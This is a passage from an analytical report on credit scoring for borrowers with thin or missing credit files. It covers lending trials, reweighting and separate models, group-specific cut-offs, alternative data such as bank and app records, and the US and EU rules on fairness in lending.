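In the earlier example, suppose the lender thinks there is a 40% chance that Group A's true default rate is 10% and a 60% chance that it is 20%. Its average estimate is still 16%, so it would normally refuse everyone. Instead, it runs a trial, lending to 100 of the next 200 applicants, chosen at random. The lender earns an average of $30,000 from the trial if the true rate is 10% and loses an average of $40,000 if it is 20%, so the expected cost is $12,000.

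The lender then adds the 100 outcomes to its original 50 and resumes lending if the combined default rate is below 14.3%. If the true rate is 10%, the lender has an 88% chance of resuming, and it will then earn $60,000 a round. If the true rate is 20%, it has a 5% chance of resuming by mistake, and it will then lose $80,000 a round. Overall, the trial raises the lender's expected profit by about $19,000 a round, so it pays for itself after one round.

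A trial is much less worthwhile for the lender when the group is smaller. With 20 applicants a round instead of 200, the lender would need five rounds to make 100 loans, and the expected gain afterwards would be only $1,900 a round. Lenders therefore have the least reason to experiment with small groups, whose data are scarcest. They may also lose some of the gain to rivals, who can offer the new borrowers loans once they have good credit files. The trial can also harm borrowers. If the true default rate is 20%, about 20 people in the trial will default and damage their credit files.

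Karlan and Zinman (2010) ran a trial in South Africa with a lender that charged about 200% annual interest. The lender encouraged its loan officers to approve a random selection of applicants they had narrowly refused. On average, the selected applicants did better than the others on a wide range of measures, and there was some evidence that the loans were profitable. The lender therefore seems to have been too strict near the cut-off. But interest that high can cover many defaults, so the same borrowers might have been unprofitable at the rate of an ordinary car loan. The trial also provides little evidence about applicants far from the cut-off, whereas Monedo's random sample included all kinds of applicants and performed badly.

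### Does the loop explain score gaps in the US?

Bakker and colleagues found that Black and white Americans gain accounts at similar rates, which suggests that refusals are not keeping young Black Americans' credit files thin. The two groups differ much more in repayment, which explains most of the gap in their average scores. At age 30, 73% of Black people have fallen at least 90 days behind on a payment in the previous four years, compared with 36% of white people.

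The gap also doesn't grow with age, though it would if each refusal led to worse data and more refusals. In 2020, the average scores of Black and white Americans were 95 points apart at age 25 and 92 points apart at age 60. These are different generations, so the comparison is only suggestive. And US scores understate Black borrowers' average risk, whereas a loop that preserved overestimates would make the scores overstate it.

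A bank's refusal may not keep a person's data scarce, partly because they can still build up a credit file with a store card or a student loan. Phone and utility contracts may not help if those companies report only unpaid bills.

Individual credit scores are very persistent. Bakker and colleagues sorted people in their twenties into fifths by their 2008 scores. The average gap between the second and fourth fifths was 134 points in 2008 and 122 points in 2020. The loop of refusals and scarce data could explain this persistence, but so could lasting differences in people's circumstances or habits.

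The number of accounts is also a crude measure of access. It doesn't show whether people have low limits or high interest rates, and an average can hide a minority whom every lender refuses. The loop is more plausible for recent migrants, most of whom are missing from these data. A lender that has few migrant customers and can't see their foreign loans has little evidence that would change its estimate of their risk.

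## Would more balanced training data or better models help?

Balancing the training data between groups has done almost nothing to close the accuracy gap in US credit scores. Better models make scores more accurate for every group, but researchers disagree about whether they narrow the gap much. All of this evidence comes from very large datasets, so it may not apply to a lender with a few hundred borrowers from a given group.

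### Reweighting and separate models

When a group's sample is small, two obvious remedies are to give the group more weight in training or to give it a model of its own. Blattner and Nelson tried both on 364,979 mortgage applicants, of whom 22.9% were minority and 28.3% were low-income. They used a logit model with 35 features from the credit file, and a random forest and an XGBoost model with 219 features each. A random forest averages many decision trees, while XGBoost adds trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

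Reweighting gave the two groups equal total weight, so each minority applicant counted as about 3.4 people. The table shows how much lower the AUC was for each disadvantaged group than for everyone else.

| | Logit | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority gap, one model for everyone | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.047 |
| Minority gap, reweighted data | 0.048 | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| Minority gap, separate models | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.048 |
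| Low-income gap, one model for everyone | 0.082 | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| Low-income gap, reweighted data | 0.080 | 0.072 | 0.076 |
| Low-income gap, separate models | 0.082 | 0.073 | 0.074 |

Neither remedy made a noticeable difference. This agrees with the Federal Reserve Board's earlier experiment, in which estimating the weights from white borrowers' data alone hardly changed Black people's scores.

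A separate model for each group helps only if the same credit file implies a different risk in each group. Blattner and Nelson considered the possibility that the risk does differ, but that flexible models already inferred group membership and adjusted for the difference. XGBoost could do this to some extent, since it predicted minority status from credit files with an AUC of 0.73. But a logit model predicts group membership less accurately, and separate logit models didn't help either. The separate models also relied on much the same features, with effects of similar size. The most likely explanation is that credit files predict default in much the same way for both groups.

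Unlike AUC, the mean squared error (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome) reflects errors that shift a whole group's estimates by the same amount. For minority applicants, separate models lowered it from 0.142 to 0.140 with logit but raised it from 0.124 to 0.125 with XGBoost. A group-wide error of 4.5 percentage points adds about 0.002, so the separate logit model may have corrected an error of that size without ranking people any better. For Black borrowers, such a correction would probably lower scores, since Bakker and colleagues found that scores understate their average risk.

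### What if the lender has only 400 borrowers from a group?

Blattner and Nelson's training data included about 84,000 minority applicants. They cut the non-minority sample to the same size by discarding about 70% of it, and XGBoost's AUC for non-minority applicants fell only from 0.887 to 0.884. With samples this large, more records make little difference, so the experiment can't show what happens when a group has very few records.

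Suppose a lender has 10,000 past borrowers, including 400 migrants, of whom 32 defaulted. To make the groups count equally, it has to count each migrant 24 times. It still has only 32 migrant defaulters to learn from, and any quirk of theirs now has 24 times the influence. Reweighting also makes the model less certain about patterns that migrants share with everyone else. A standard formula for the effective sample size is

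(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

which gives 19,200² / 240,000 = 1,536. The lender would estimate the shared patterns about as precisely as if it had 1,536 borrowers instead of 10,000. In Blattner and Nelson's data, the same calculation gives about 258,000 instead of 365,000, which is still plenty.

A separate model for the migrants would have to estimate 35 weights from 32 defaulters. Whether that is worth trying depends on how different the migrants are. Take a single feature, the number of missed payments, and suppose it has a standard deviation of 1. With a default rate of 8%, the standard error of its estimated effect on default risk is

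√(0.08 × 0.92 / n)

or about 1.4 percentage points for 400 borrowers and 0.09 points for 84,000. If a missed payment raises risk by 1 point less for migrants than for others, a pooled model gets the effect wrong by almost 1 point. A separate model would usually do worse than that with 400 borrowers, and far better with 84,000. If the difference is 6 points, a separate model is better even with 400.

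Pooling is therefore a sensible default for a small lender if the group resembles its other borrowers. Blattner and Nelson's result is some evidence that this is true of US minorities as a whole, but weaker evidence for recent migrants, who make up only part of that category. If a group does differ, a lender with 400 records from it needs more borrowers from the group, or a model trained on many lenders' data, because using the same records differently won't fix the problem.

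### A more optimistic result

Albanesi and Vamossy argue in *Credit Scores* that better models can do much more for disadvantaged groups. They built a model that combines a neural network with boosted trees, using Experian files on a representative sample of a million US households. They trained it on one quarter's data at a time and tested it on data from two years later. Its average AUC was 0.906, compared with 0.856 for a widely used conventional score.

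They also sorted people into the industry's five risk bands, from deep subprime to superprime, and found that the new model would move 47% of subprime borrowers to a different band. Among people the conventional score rated subprime, 17% of those the model rated near prime defaulted, compared with 48% of those it also rated subprime.

The improvement was largest for disadvantaged groups. The AUC rose by 0.12 for people in the poorest fifth, 0.08 for people in mostly Black and Hispanic postcodes and 0.06 for people under 30, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for everyone else.

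Albanesi and Vamossy suggest that conventional scores put too much weight on features that count against newcomers. Length of credit history explains 8% of the variation in their model's rankings, compared with 15% for the conventional score. New credit and the mix of account types each explain 5%, compared with 10%. However, the two sets of figures may not be comparable, because those for the conventional score come from a scoring company's consumer website, while the researchers calculated their own with a statistical method.

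### Do the two papers conflict?

| | Blattner and Nelson | Albanesi and Vamossy |
|---|---|---|
| People | Mortgage applicants | Anyone with a credit file |
| Default | 90 days late on a card, car loan or home-equity loan | 90 days late on any debt except collections |
| Minority | Guessed from name and address | Lives in a postcode where most people are Black or Hispanic |
| Low income | Poorest quarter | Poorest fifth |
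| Existing score | VantageScore 3.0 | Unnamed conventional score |
| Minority gap in AUC, existing score | 0.055 | 0.062 |
| Minority gap in AUC, best new model | 0.047 | 0.029 |
| Low-income gap in AUC, existing score | 0.086 | 0.132 |
| Low-income gap in AUC, best new model | 0.077 | 0.053 |

Albanesi and Vamossy didn't test balancing the data, so the papers don't conflict on that point. Both papers report that machine learning improves accuracy for every group, but they differ on how much it narrows the accuracy gaps between groups. Blattner and Nelson's best model narrowed the minority gap by about 15% and the low-income gap by 10%, while Albanesi and Vamossy's narrowed them by 53% and 60%.

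Part of the difference may come from people who were already in default. Albanesi and Vamossy kept them in the data, although credit modellers normally leave them out (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022, *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*). In Albanesi and Vamossy's sample, 7.8% of people were already 90 days behind, and 18.4% counted as defaulting over the next two years, so people already in default could make up as much as two-fifths of the defaulters.

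It is easy to predict that someone in default will still be in default next quarter. Suppose the new model and the conventional score are equally good at predicting new defaults, with an AUC of 0.84. The new model ranks everyone already in default below every repayer, while the conventional score ranks them below only 88% of repayers on average. If they make up two-fifths of defaulters, the overall AUCs are

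new model: 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 1.00 = 0.904
conventional score: 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.88 = 0.856

These are almost exactly the published averages, even though the new model is no better at predicting new defaults. The example shows how misleading the comparison could be, but doesn't show that this is what happened. The distortion would be greatest for groups with many people in default, and 36% of the poorest fifth had a delinquency on file, compared with 13% of everyone else.

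Some of the gain from Albanesi and Vamossy's model could come from fresher data and fewer limits on the model. They retrained it every quarter, while a commercial score may rely on much older data. Scoring companies also accept limits on their models to make scores easier to explain.

The improvement is probably at least partly real. Meursault and colleagues excluded people already in default and still found that XGBoost predicted better than a logit model in both poorer and richer neighbourhoods. But both models remained less accurate in the poorer ones. A better model would therefore probably help disadvantaged borrowers, but close less of the gap than Albanesi and Vamossy's figures suggest.

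Albanesi and Vamossy found a larger role for thin files than Blattner and Nelson did. They calculated that the conventional score's AUC for minority borrowers would rise by 0.019, or about 30% of the gap, if thin files were as rare among them as among other people. Equalising past delinquencies would raise it by only 0.013. With the new model, equalising thin files would add only 0.004. If that holds up, conventional scores make poor use of the information in thin files, and a better model could avoid some of the harm from thin files without new data.

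### Who gains from a more accurate model?

A model can become more accurate for a group and still rate that group as riskier. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared a random forest with a logit model for US mortgages. According to Albanesi and Vamossy's summary, the random forest improved predictions for every group, but Black and white Hispanic borrowers became worse off relative to white and Asian borrowers. Fuster and colleagues attribute this to the random forest's greater flexibility.

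Flexibility can have this effect even if the model never infers anyone's race. Suppose equal numbers of borrowers have high, middling and low savings, and their true default risks are 5%, 6% and 13%. A simple model that fits a straight line estimates 4%, 8% and 12%. A flexible model estimates all three correctly, so people with middling savings look safer than before and everyone else looks riskier. If most members of a group have low savings, most of that group will look riskier under the flexible model.

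Albanesi and Vamossy's results on average rankings depend on the sample. In the full sample, people in mostly Black and Hispanic postcodes gained about 1 percentile relative to others, or 5.5 points on the conventional score. In a smaller sample of mortgage borrowers whose race was recorded, Black and Hispanic borrowers lost about 1 percentile relative to others. The researchers attribute the reversal to mortgage borrowers being an unusual group. The switch from postcodes to recorded race could also have contributed, since using postcodes hid a large racial gap in VantageScore's study.

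The loss among mortgage borrowers fits both Fuster and colleagues' result and the evidence that current scores understate Black borrowers' risk. The gains for other groups look more robust. Relative to others, people in the poorest fifth rose by 4.5 percentiles in the full sample and 3.0 in the mortgage sample, and people under 30 rose by more than 2 in both.

Meursault and colleagues object to Fuster and colleagues counting everyone whose score rises as a winner. Someone who gets a loan because of a higher score and then defaults may end up worse off.

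### Different cut-offs for different groups

A lender can also keep the same model and change the cut-off. Meursault and colleagues tested this with Equifax data from 2000 to 2021, dividing people by neighbourhood income instead of race. They classed a neighbourhood as poorer if its median income was below 80% of the median for the surrounding metropolitan area, or for the state outside metropolitan areas. They assumed that a default costs a lender four times what a repaid loan earns, and chose the cut-off that maximised profit.

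With a single cut-off, the XGBoost model approved 91% of good payers in richer neighbourhoods and 85% in poorer ones. The researchers then lowered the cut-off for poorer neighbourhoods until both figures were about 91%. This cost the lender about 0.6% of its profit. A lender that switched from a logit model to XGBoost at the same time would still increase its profit, from just under 990 to nearly 995 on a scale where 1,000 is the maximum. But a lender that already used XGBoost would lose the 0.6%.

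The lower cut-off also approves more people who will default. According to the paper, these borrowers rose from 2.3% to 4.1% of all residents of poorer neighbourhoods in the data, while good payers with a loan rose from 58.6% to 68.2%. These figures can't all be right, because 9.6 more good payers and 1.8 more defaulters per 100 people would raise the lender's profit by 9.6 − 4 × 1.8 = 2.4 units instead of reducing it. The 58.6% should probably be near 64%, which would fit both the rise from 85% to 91% and the loss of profit. In that case, the lower cut-off approves about two and a half more good payers for each extra defaulter.

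Separate cut-offs change which mistakes a lender makes, but give it no new information about who will repay. The lender rejects fewer good payers in poorer neighbourhoods, but more people there take on debts they can't repay.

### "Reweighing" is something else

Research on fair machine learning uses the similar term "reweighing" for a method with a different purpose. It adjusts the training data so that default appears equally common in every group. Each record gets the weight

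(group's share of borrowers × outcome's share of borrowers) / share of borrowers with both

Suppose a minority makes up 20% of borrowers and defaults at 25%, while 15.2% of all borrowers default. A minority defaulter gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.152 / 0.05 = 0.61, and a minority repayer gets 0.2 × 0.848 / 0.15 = 1.13. The minority's total weight is still 20%, so this weighting doesn't make up for a small sample of minority borrowers. It trains the model as if the minority defaulted no more often than anyone else, which tends to raise minority approvals but understates the minority's risk if the recorded difference in default rates is real.

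*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) tests reweighing on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. Reweighing raised the approval rate of a disadvantaged group, identified by surname and postcode, from 67% to 85% of the rate for other applicants. The AUC fell only from 0.734 to 0.723. A neural network with no fairness adjustment had a higher AUC of 0.792, but it approved the disadvantaged group at 58% of the rate for other applicants.

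These figures deserve little weight because the paper's results are inconsistent. It gives the original gap in approval rates as 5.7 percentage points. With a ratio of 67%, that means the model approved about 12% of the disadvantaged group and 17% of others. About 85% of applicants repaid, so a model that approved so few could classify at most a third of applicants correctly, yet the paper reports an accuracy of 78.5%.

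Public datasets don't offer a much better test. *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (Giang, Doan and colleagues, 2024) compares six fairness methods on five datasets of 690 to 50,000 records. It defines groups by sex, age, education or marital status, not by ethnicity or migration. In the smallest dataset, the outcome is whether the lender approved the application, so even a perfect model would only reproduce the lender's decisions.

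### What the law requires and forbids

The EU's AI Act treats assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use of AI. Article 10 requires the training and test data for such systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative", with suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom lenders will use them. These rules apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A 2026 amendment postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one of those standards had appeared, on quality management.

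A perfectly representative sample can still contain very few defaulters from a small group, and it adds no information to thin credit files. The rule could help more where a lender uses a model trained on another country's borrowers, or one trained on its existing customers when it is about to lend to different people.

The version of Article 10 adopted in 2024 also lets developers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That permission may matter more than the requirement for representative data, because a lender can't check calibration for a group without knowing who belongs to it.

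In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to use race, sex, national origin and several other characteristics in credit decisions. Blattner and Nelson's results suggest that the ban reduces accuracy only slightly. Bakker and colleagues estimate that using race would widen the gap in scores, so the ban probably also protects Black borrowers on average. But the ban makes it legally risky for lenders to correct overestimates of recent immigrants' risk, because doing so could amount to using national origin.

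The evidence gives less support to the limits on collecting such data. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally stops lenders from asking about race except for mortgages or to test their own compliance. Many lenders therefore have to guess race from names or addresses, and a poor guess can hide a large calibration error. From January 2028, some lenders will have to report data on small-business loans, according to the accounting firm KPMG, but this won't help with consumer loans.

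In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended Regulation B so that it no longer recognises disparate impact, meaning liability for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, sets out the changes, which took effect on 21 July. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments the bureau received opposed the rule, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). Lenders may still look for a model that is just as accurate and refuses fewer minority applicants, but they now have less legal reason to do so. The Fair Housing Act, which the rule doesn't amend, also covers mortgages. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* points out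 that it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the law.

The new rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, which let lenders favour disadvantaged groups under a written plan. In 2022, Meursault and colleagues thought it unclear whether ordinary lending rules allowed a lower cut-off for poorer neighbourhoods, and suggested these programs as a way to try one. The consumer-law group NCLC says that the rule "practically eliminates" them for for-profit lenders. A bank could still argue that neighbourhood income is a neutral criterion, but that argument would fail if a court decided that the bank had chosen it as a stand-in for race.

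## Would other kinds of data about borrowers help?

Alternative data is information from outside the credit file, such as bank-account cash flow, rent, phone use or job history. It can help lenders a lot with people with thin credit files or none, but it adds little for people with full files. Better information also makes some people look riskier, so some of them lose access to credit.

### What a second signal adds

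In the earlier example of borrowers with identical clean files, two-thirds have a 3% risk of default and one-third have a 21% risk, so the lender estimates everyone's risk at 9%. Suppose there are 3,000 of them and the lender can now see their bank statements. Of the safe borrowers, 80% have gone six months without an overdraft, compared with 30% of the risky ones.

| | Safe borrowers | Risky borrowers | Estimated risk |
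|---|---|---|---|
| No overdraft | 1,600 | 300 | 5.8% |
| Overdraft | 400 | 700 | 14.5% |

The average estimate is still 9%, but individual estimates have fallen for 1,900 people and risen for 1,100. A lender with a cut-off of 8% used to refuse all 3,000 and now approves 1,900. A lender with the 14.3% cut-off for Ana's car loan used to approve all 3,000 and now refuses 1,100, including 400 safe borrowers.

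How much a second signal helps depends on whether its errors are independent of the first signal's. In the earlier model with normal distributions, suppose true creditworthiness has a variance of 1 and a thin file has a reliability of 0.4, which means that its noise has a variance of 1.5. The file leaves the lender with a remaining variance of 0.6. The precisions of independent signals add up, so a second signal that is just as noisy reduces the remaining variance to

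1 / (1 + 1/1.5 + 1/1.5) = 0.43

If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because one illness caused both the overdraft and the missed payment, the remaining variance falls only to 0.57. If the credit file already has a reliability of 0.8, even an independent second signal reduces the remaining variance only from 0.20 to 0.18. Alternative data should therefore matter most for people with thin files.

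### Borrowers whom conventional scores misjudge

The most useful studies track repayment by people whom a conventional lender would have refused. *Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) examines 770,523 loans from Upstart, a US online platform that considers education and job history as well as credit files. Upstart supplied the data and employs one of the three authors, though the paper states that their agreement with the company protected their independence. The average loan was about $11,700 at 22% interest, and the average borrower had a credit score of 653.

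To work out whom a conventional lender would have refused, the researchers used a model that Upstart had developed with the CFPB for regulatory reporting and that excludes alternative data. This model would have refused 70% of the people with scores below 640 who got a loan through Upstart. The published version of *Invisible Primes* reports that Upstart approves 15% to 30% of the low-scoring applicants whom traditional models reject. The second figure is a better guide to a refused applicant's chances, because the first covers only people who got a loan.

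Upstart's investors earned at least as much on loans to people with low scores as on its other loans. Those returns came at 22% interest, so they don't show that a lender charging less could have lent to the same people profitably. Di Maggio and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the improvement in accuracy to the extra data and the rest to a more sophisticated model. The people who benefited most had short credit histories, advanced degrees or salaried jobs. People whom only the traditional model would have accepted tended to be older, with longer credit histories, and fewer of them had been to college.

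Among Upstart's borrowers, people with a score of 620 defaulted about as often as people with a score of 660. This result is weaker than it looks, because Upstart presumably approves someone with a score of 620 only if the rest of their application is strong, which makes its low-scoring borrowers safer than most people with similar scores. Among applicants whom Upstart disqualified, those with higher scores did default less often on their credit cards.

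The researchers also found that low-scoring applicants who got a loan were 2.8 percentage points less likely to default on their credit cards than similar applicants who didn't, compared with an average default rate of 14%. Most people used these loans to pay off credit cards, which could make card defaults rarer for a while without making anyone better off. But the borrowers' credit scores also rose, and more of them bought a first home. Comparisons of people just above and below Upstart's automatic limits on debt and past bankruptcy gave similar results.

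### People with no credit history

Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024), in *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, studied people whom a lender that requires a credit score would have refused. RappiCard, a Mexican card issuer part-owned by the delivery app Rappi, provided data on 686,277 applicants without a score. It had used simple rules to approve 136,062 of them. The study's funders included the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and the Gates Foundation.

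The researchers trained an XGBoost model to predict which cardholders would fall more than 60 days behind. It used their delivery orders, how they paid for them, their type of phone and email provider, and some data on their neighbourhood. On cardholders it hadn't seen, the model had an AUC of 0.752. In an update with about 155,000 cards, Chioda and colleagues (2025) report 0.796. VantageScore 3.0 had an AUC of 0.72 for US mortgage applicants with one or two accounts, although the populations differ too much for a strict comparison.

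The model was less accurate for people who had rarely used the app, so a short order history causes much the same problem as a thin credit file.

| Orders on the app | AUC, 2024 version | AUC, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 0.707 | 0.741 |
| 6 to 12 | 0.742 | 0.764 |
| 27 or more | 0.777 | 0.850 |

Even the customers in the bottom row had no credit score, so the order history partly took the place of a credit file. But the type of phone and similar details mattered more than the orders. Leaving out those details lowered the AUC by 0.044 in the first version and 0.124 in the second, while leaving out the orders lowered it by less than 0.03 in both.

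RappiCard refused or never issued cards to about four-fifths of these applicants, and nobody knows how they would have repaid. Approving some of them at random would have helped to show this. The approved customers were risky on average. In the 2025 version, they paid an average interest rate of 78%, and 22% fell at least 60 days behind within a year. A model that ranks such people well can find the safer ones, but many of those may still be too risky for an ordinary bank.

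Chioda and colleagues cite two studies from elsewhere, with varying results. In an Indian study, the AUC was 0.674 for people without a credit history and 0.738 for people with one. Björkegren and Grissen (2020) used mobile phone records in South America and got an AUC of 0.719 for people without a credit history. In all of these studies, the lender could do far better than guess.

### Bank data for people with full credit files

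In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, Zhao and Cochran (2025) used bank-account data on 424,546 Americans who opened a new credit account in 2018 or early 2019 to predict who would default on that account within 12 months. The 1,976 features they built from balances and transactions included the number of days with a negative balance and the share of income going to regular debt payments. Zhao and Cochran work for FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, and JPMorgan Chase and Capital One funded the study.

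Bank data alone gave an AUC of up to 0.799, so they contain useful information. But adding them to credit bureau data raised the AUC only from 0.865 to 0.868 with a logit model, and from 0.883 to 0.885 with XGBoost. Switching from logit to XGBoost with credit bureau data alone raised the AUC about six times as much as adding bank data to the logit model.

This seems to contradict Di Maggio and colleagues, who found that data mattered more than the model. The results probably differ because the two studies cover different people. Zhao and Cochran's sample leans towards people with good scores and higher incomes, and everyone in it had been approved for credit. It included only about 3,000 people who had scores but no more than two accounts. At the sample's overall default rate of 2.25%, that is about 70 defaulters, which the researchers thought too few to report results for the group. They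 believe bank data would have helped more in a sample with more thin files, and the calculation above suggests the same.

The gains were also uneven within the sample. Adding bank data to a conventional score raised the AUC from 0.837 to 0.848 for people with no serious delinquency on file, but only from 0.728 to 0.730 for people with a recent one. That is encouraging, because much of the unexplained accuracy gap that Blattner and Nelson found was among people who had never defaulted. But bank data did little to narrow the accuracy gaps between groups. With XGBoost, the AUC gap between white borrowers and Black and Hispanic borrowers narrowed from 0.014 to 0.012, and the gap between higher and lower incomes narrowed from 0.041 to 0.037. With logit, neither gap narrowed.

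Zhao and Cochran also simulated a lender that approves anyone with an estimated risk of 3% or less, using logit models.

| Applicants approved | Credit score only | Score and bank data |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 65.2% | 66.3% |
| Lower income | 41.4% | 38.2% |
| Higher income | 69.7% | 71.5% |
| Black and Hispanic | 56.8% | 57.5% |
| White | 68.9% | 70.0% |

Using bank data made it harder for people on lower incomes to get credit. The lender also approved fewer of the lower-income people who went on to default (5.2% of them instead of 6.2%), so some of the new refusals helped by preventing defaults. But most of the people newly refused would probably have repaid, since even among borrowers with a 6% risk of default, 94 out of 100 repay.

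Part of this result may come from how the researchers measured income. They added up the money flowing into the bank accounts each person had linked to a data service. Someone who linked only one of several accounts would count as having a low income, and the model would use the same low figure.

Bank data could help lenders assess millions of adults who lack robust credit histories, though fewer than Zhao and Cochran suggest. They estimate 18 to 40 million, but they start from the share of people without scores in 2010. With the CFPB's 2020 share, the low estimate is about 16 million, assuming as they do that everyone without a bank account also lacks a score. Their more generous assumption, that 80% of people without scores have usable bank data, gives about 26 million.

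### Payday loans, rent and household bills

Extra data don't always help. In Blattner and Nelson's study, adding payday-loan records didn't narrow the accuracy gap. Only people who take out payday loans have such records, and many of them may already have missed payments on file. If so, the new data would mostly repeat what the lender already knew.

Rent could be more useful, because tenants pay it every month whether or not they borrow. In the earlier example, careful borrowers miss 1% of payments and careless ones miss 5%. At those rates, a careful tenant has a 79% chance of paying on time for 24 months in a row and a careless one has a 29% chance, so a careful tenant is 2.7 times as likely to have a clean rent record. For a clean credit file with two accounts and 20 payments, the ratio was 2.3. If the two records are independent, a careful tenant is about 6 times as likely as a careless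 one to have both.

Reporting rent would also put people's late payments on file. A careless tenant is 1.9 times as likely as a careful one to miss exactly one payment in 24, so that record raises a tenant's estimated risk. But the estimate often rises more if a landlord or utility company reports only that someone has missed a payment, without the payments they made on time. The ratio is then 3.3.

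Unpaid phone and utility bills often damage young Americans' credit files, so adding on-time payments could help many of them, including some with a bill in collection. But reporting every payment could hurt people who often pay a few weeks late and never let a bill reach a collector, because lenders currently can't see those late payments. A rule that lets tenants choose whether to have their rent reported would protect those who pay late, at least until lenders start to treat a missing rent record as a bad sign.

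### Do women leave fewer digital records?

Alternative data cover only the customers of the firm that collects them. In early 2023, 24% of Mexican mobile phone users had a delivery app. RappiCard's customers without a credit history were 25 years old on average, and its data would not cover an older woman in a village without deliveries. Microfinance Gateway (2026) reports that women, informal workers and very small businesses remain under-represented in lenders' portfolios despite the new scoring models.

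Women held only 38% of the cards in the 2024 RappiCard data, but they had placed slightly more orders than the men, averaging 25 compared with 23. Women who used the app therefore didn't have thinner records, and with almost 47,000 of them in the data, their sample wasn't small either. The model was still slightly less accurate for women, with an AUC of 0.744 compared with 0.757 for men. The larger problem is probably the women who never enter the data. Mexican women are 8 percentage points less likely than men to have a bank account, so bank data would also miss more women than men.

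A lender can combine sources, since someone without a delivery app may have a phone contract or an electricity bill. But to tell what each new source predicts, the lender first needs repayment records from borrowers who have that kind of data.

### Should lenders use sex as an input?

Chioda and colleagues also trained separate models for men and women. Their main model already included sex as a feature, but separate models can give every other feature a different effect for each sex. With a cut-off of 20%, the share of women the lender would approve rose from about 54% to 58%, while the share of men hardly changed. USAID (2024), one of the funders, presented this as a way to expand women's access without harming the lender's portfolio.

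The evidence for that is thin. The AUC for women fell slightly, from 0.744 to 0.740, so the separate models were no better at predicting which women would repay. The default rate among approved customers rose from 9.8% to 10.2%. For every 100 people in the test data, the separate models approved about 1.2 more people, including 0.34 more defaulters. This suggests that roughly 28% of the net additional loans would default, which is above the lender's cut-off. The gain for women may therefore come from a somewhat looser standard instead of better information. The abstract of the latest version, by Blumenstock, Chioda and colleagues (2026), doesn't mention the gender result.

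In a similar project with the lender ALNAP, about 80% of women got higher scores from a model estimated separately for each sex, according to the Financial Alliance for Women's *Gender-Differentiated Credit Scoring*. The result was preliminary, and higher scores are an improvement only if the women repay at the rate the scores predict.

The case for using borrowers' sex is reasonable where lenders underrate women. Chioda and colleagues cite a study in Chile in which lenders were 18% less likely to approve women's loan requests than equivalent requests from men, although women repaid at higher rates. Mexico now requires banks to take sex into account when they set aside money for losses. For a woman's personal loan, the rules reduce the estimated probability of default by 4%, for example from 10% to 9.6%. The US ban on using sex in credit decisions would rule out separate models for women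 and men even if a trial showed they were more accurate.

### Privacy and proxies

Bank statements can reveal a person's illnesses, religion and politics, which a lender has no need to know. Lenders can use less detailed data, as Zhao and Cochran did when they built their basic features from balances and the amounts flowing in and out, without reading descriptions of individual transactions. Lenders can also ask for consent, as they normally do when they collect bank data electronically.

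Consent gives borrowers limited protection, because lenders can draw conclusions from a refusal. In *Fintech Lending and Cashless Payments*, Ghosh, Vallée and Zeng (2026) found that small Indian businesses that relied more on digital payments were more likely to get loans and less likely to default, even after controlling for credit scores. They argue that bad borrowers have more to lose from sharing payment records, which would expose them. If this is right, lenders have reason to treat a refusal to share records as a sign of risk. In the example with overdrafts, if everyone without an overdraft shares their bank statements, the lender will estimate the risk of anyone who declines at 14.5%, including a safe borrower who simply values their privacy.

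Alternative data can also stand in for characteristics that lenders are not allowed to use. A person's type of phone or college degree partly reflects their income and, in many countries, their ethnicity. In *Fair Models in Credit*, Kim, Lessmann and colleagues (2023) studied over 100,000 Spanish microloans using data from banks, credit bureaus and applicants' devices. They found that results could look fair when each characteristic was considered separately but still be unfair to people with particular combinations of them, and that single parents and people with several children could also be disadvantaged.

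Blattner and Nelson's XGBoost model could partly predict minority status from credit files, so these contain proxies too. A lender can check whether a new feature is only a proxy by testing whether it still predicts default among people of the same group, as the Federal Reserve Board did with length of credit history and age. A feature that passes may still be a poor choice, because US lenders have to tell refused applicants the main reasons, and someone can act on "frequent overdrafts" far more easily than on "type of phone".

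### What lenders and regulators do now

US regulators favour bank data over data on people's phones or education. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Alternative Data* (2026), which reprints a 2025 Federal Reserve Board overview, says that financial data have shown the most promise for responsible use, and singles out cash-flow data for small loans. Supervision can be awkward when a model changes quickly. In 2017 the CFPB told Upstart in a letter that it didn't plan to take action over the company's model. In 2022 Upstart asked to end the arrangement so that it could add many new variables without waiting for the bureau's review.

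Mortgage lenders have changed less. Fannie Mae now accepts VantageScore 4.0, but that score still uses only what is in the credit file, so a tenant's rent payments do not count if the landlord does not report them.

Some lenders are instead trying to extract more information from the credit file itself. Affirm, a US buy-now-pay-later company, now uses a model built on a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. According to PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026), the model uses the order and timing of events in a person's credit history and approves some people whom the company's older models declined, including people with no FICO score. These are the company's own claims, and approvals alone don't show that the model is more accurate. That depends on whether the newly approved customers repay as well as Affirm predicted.
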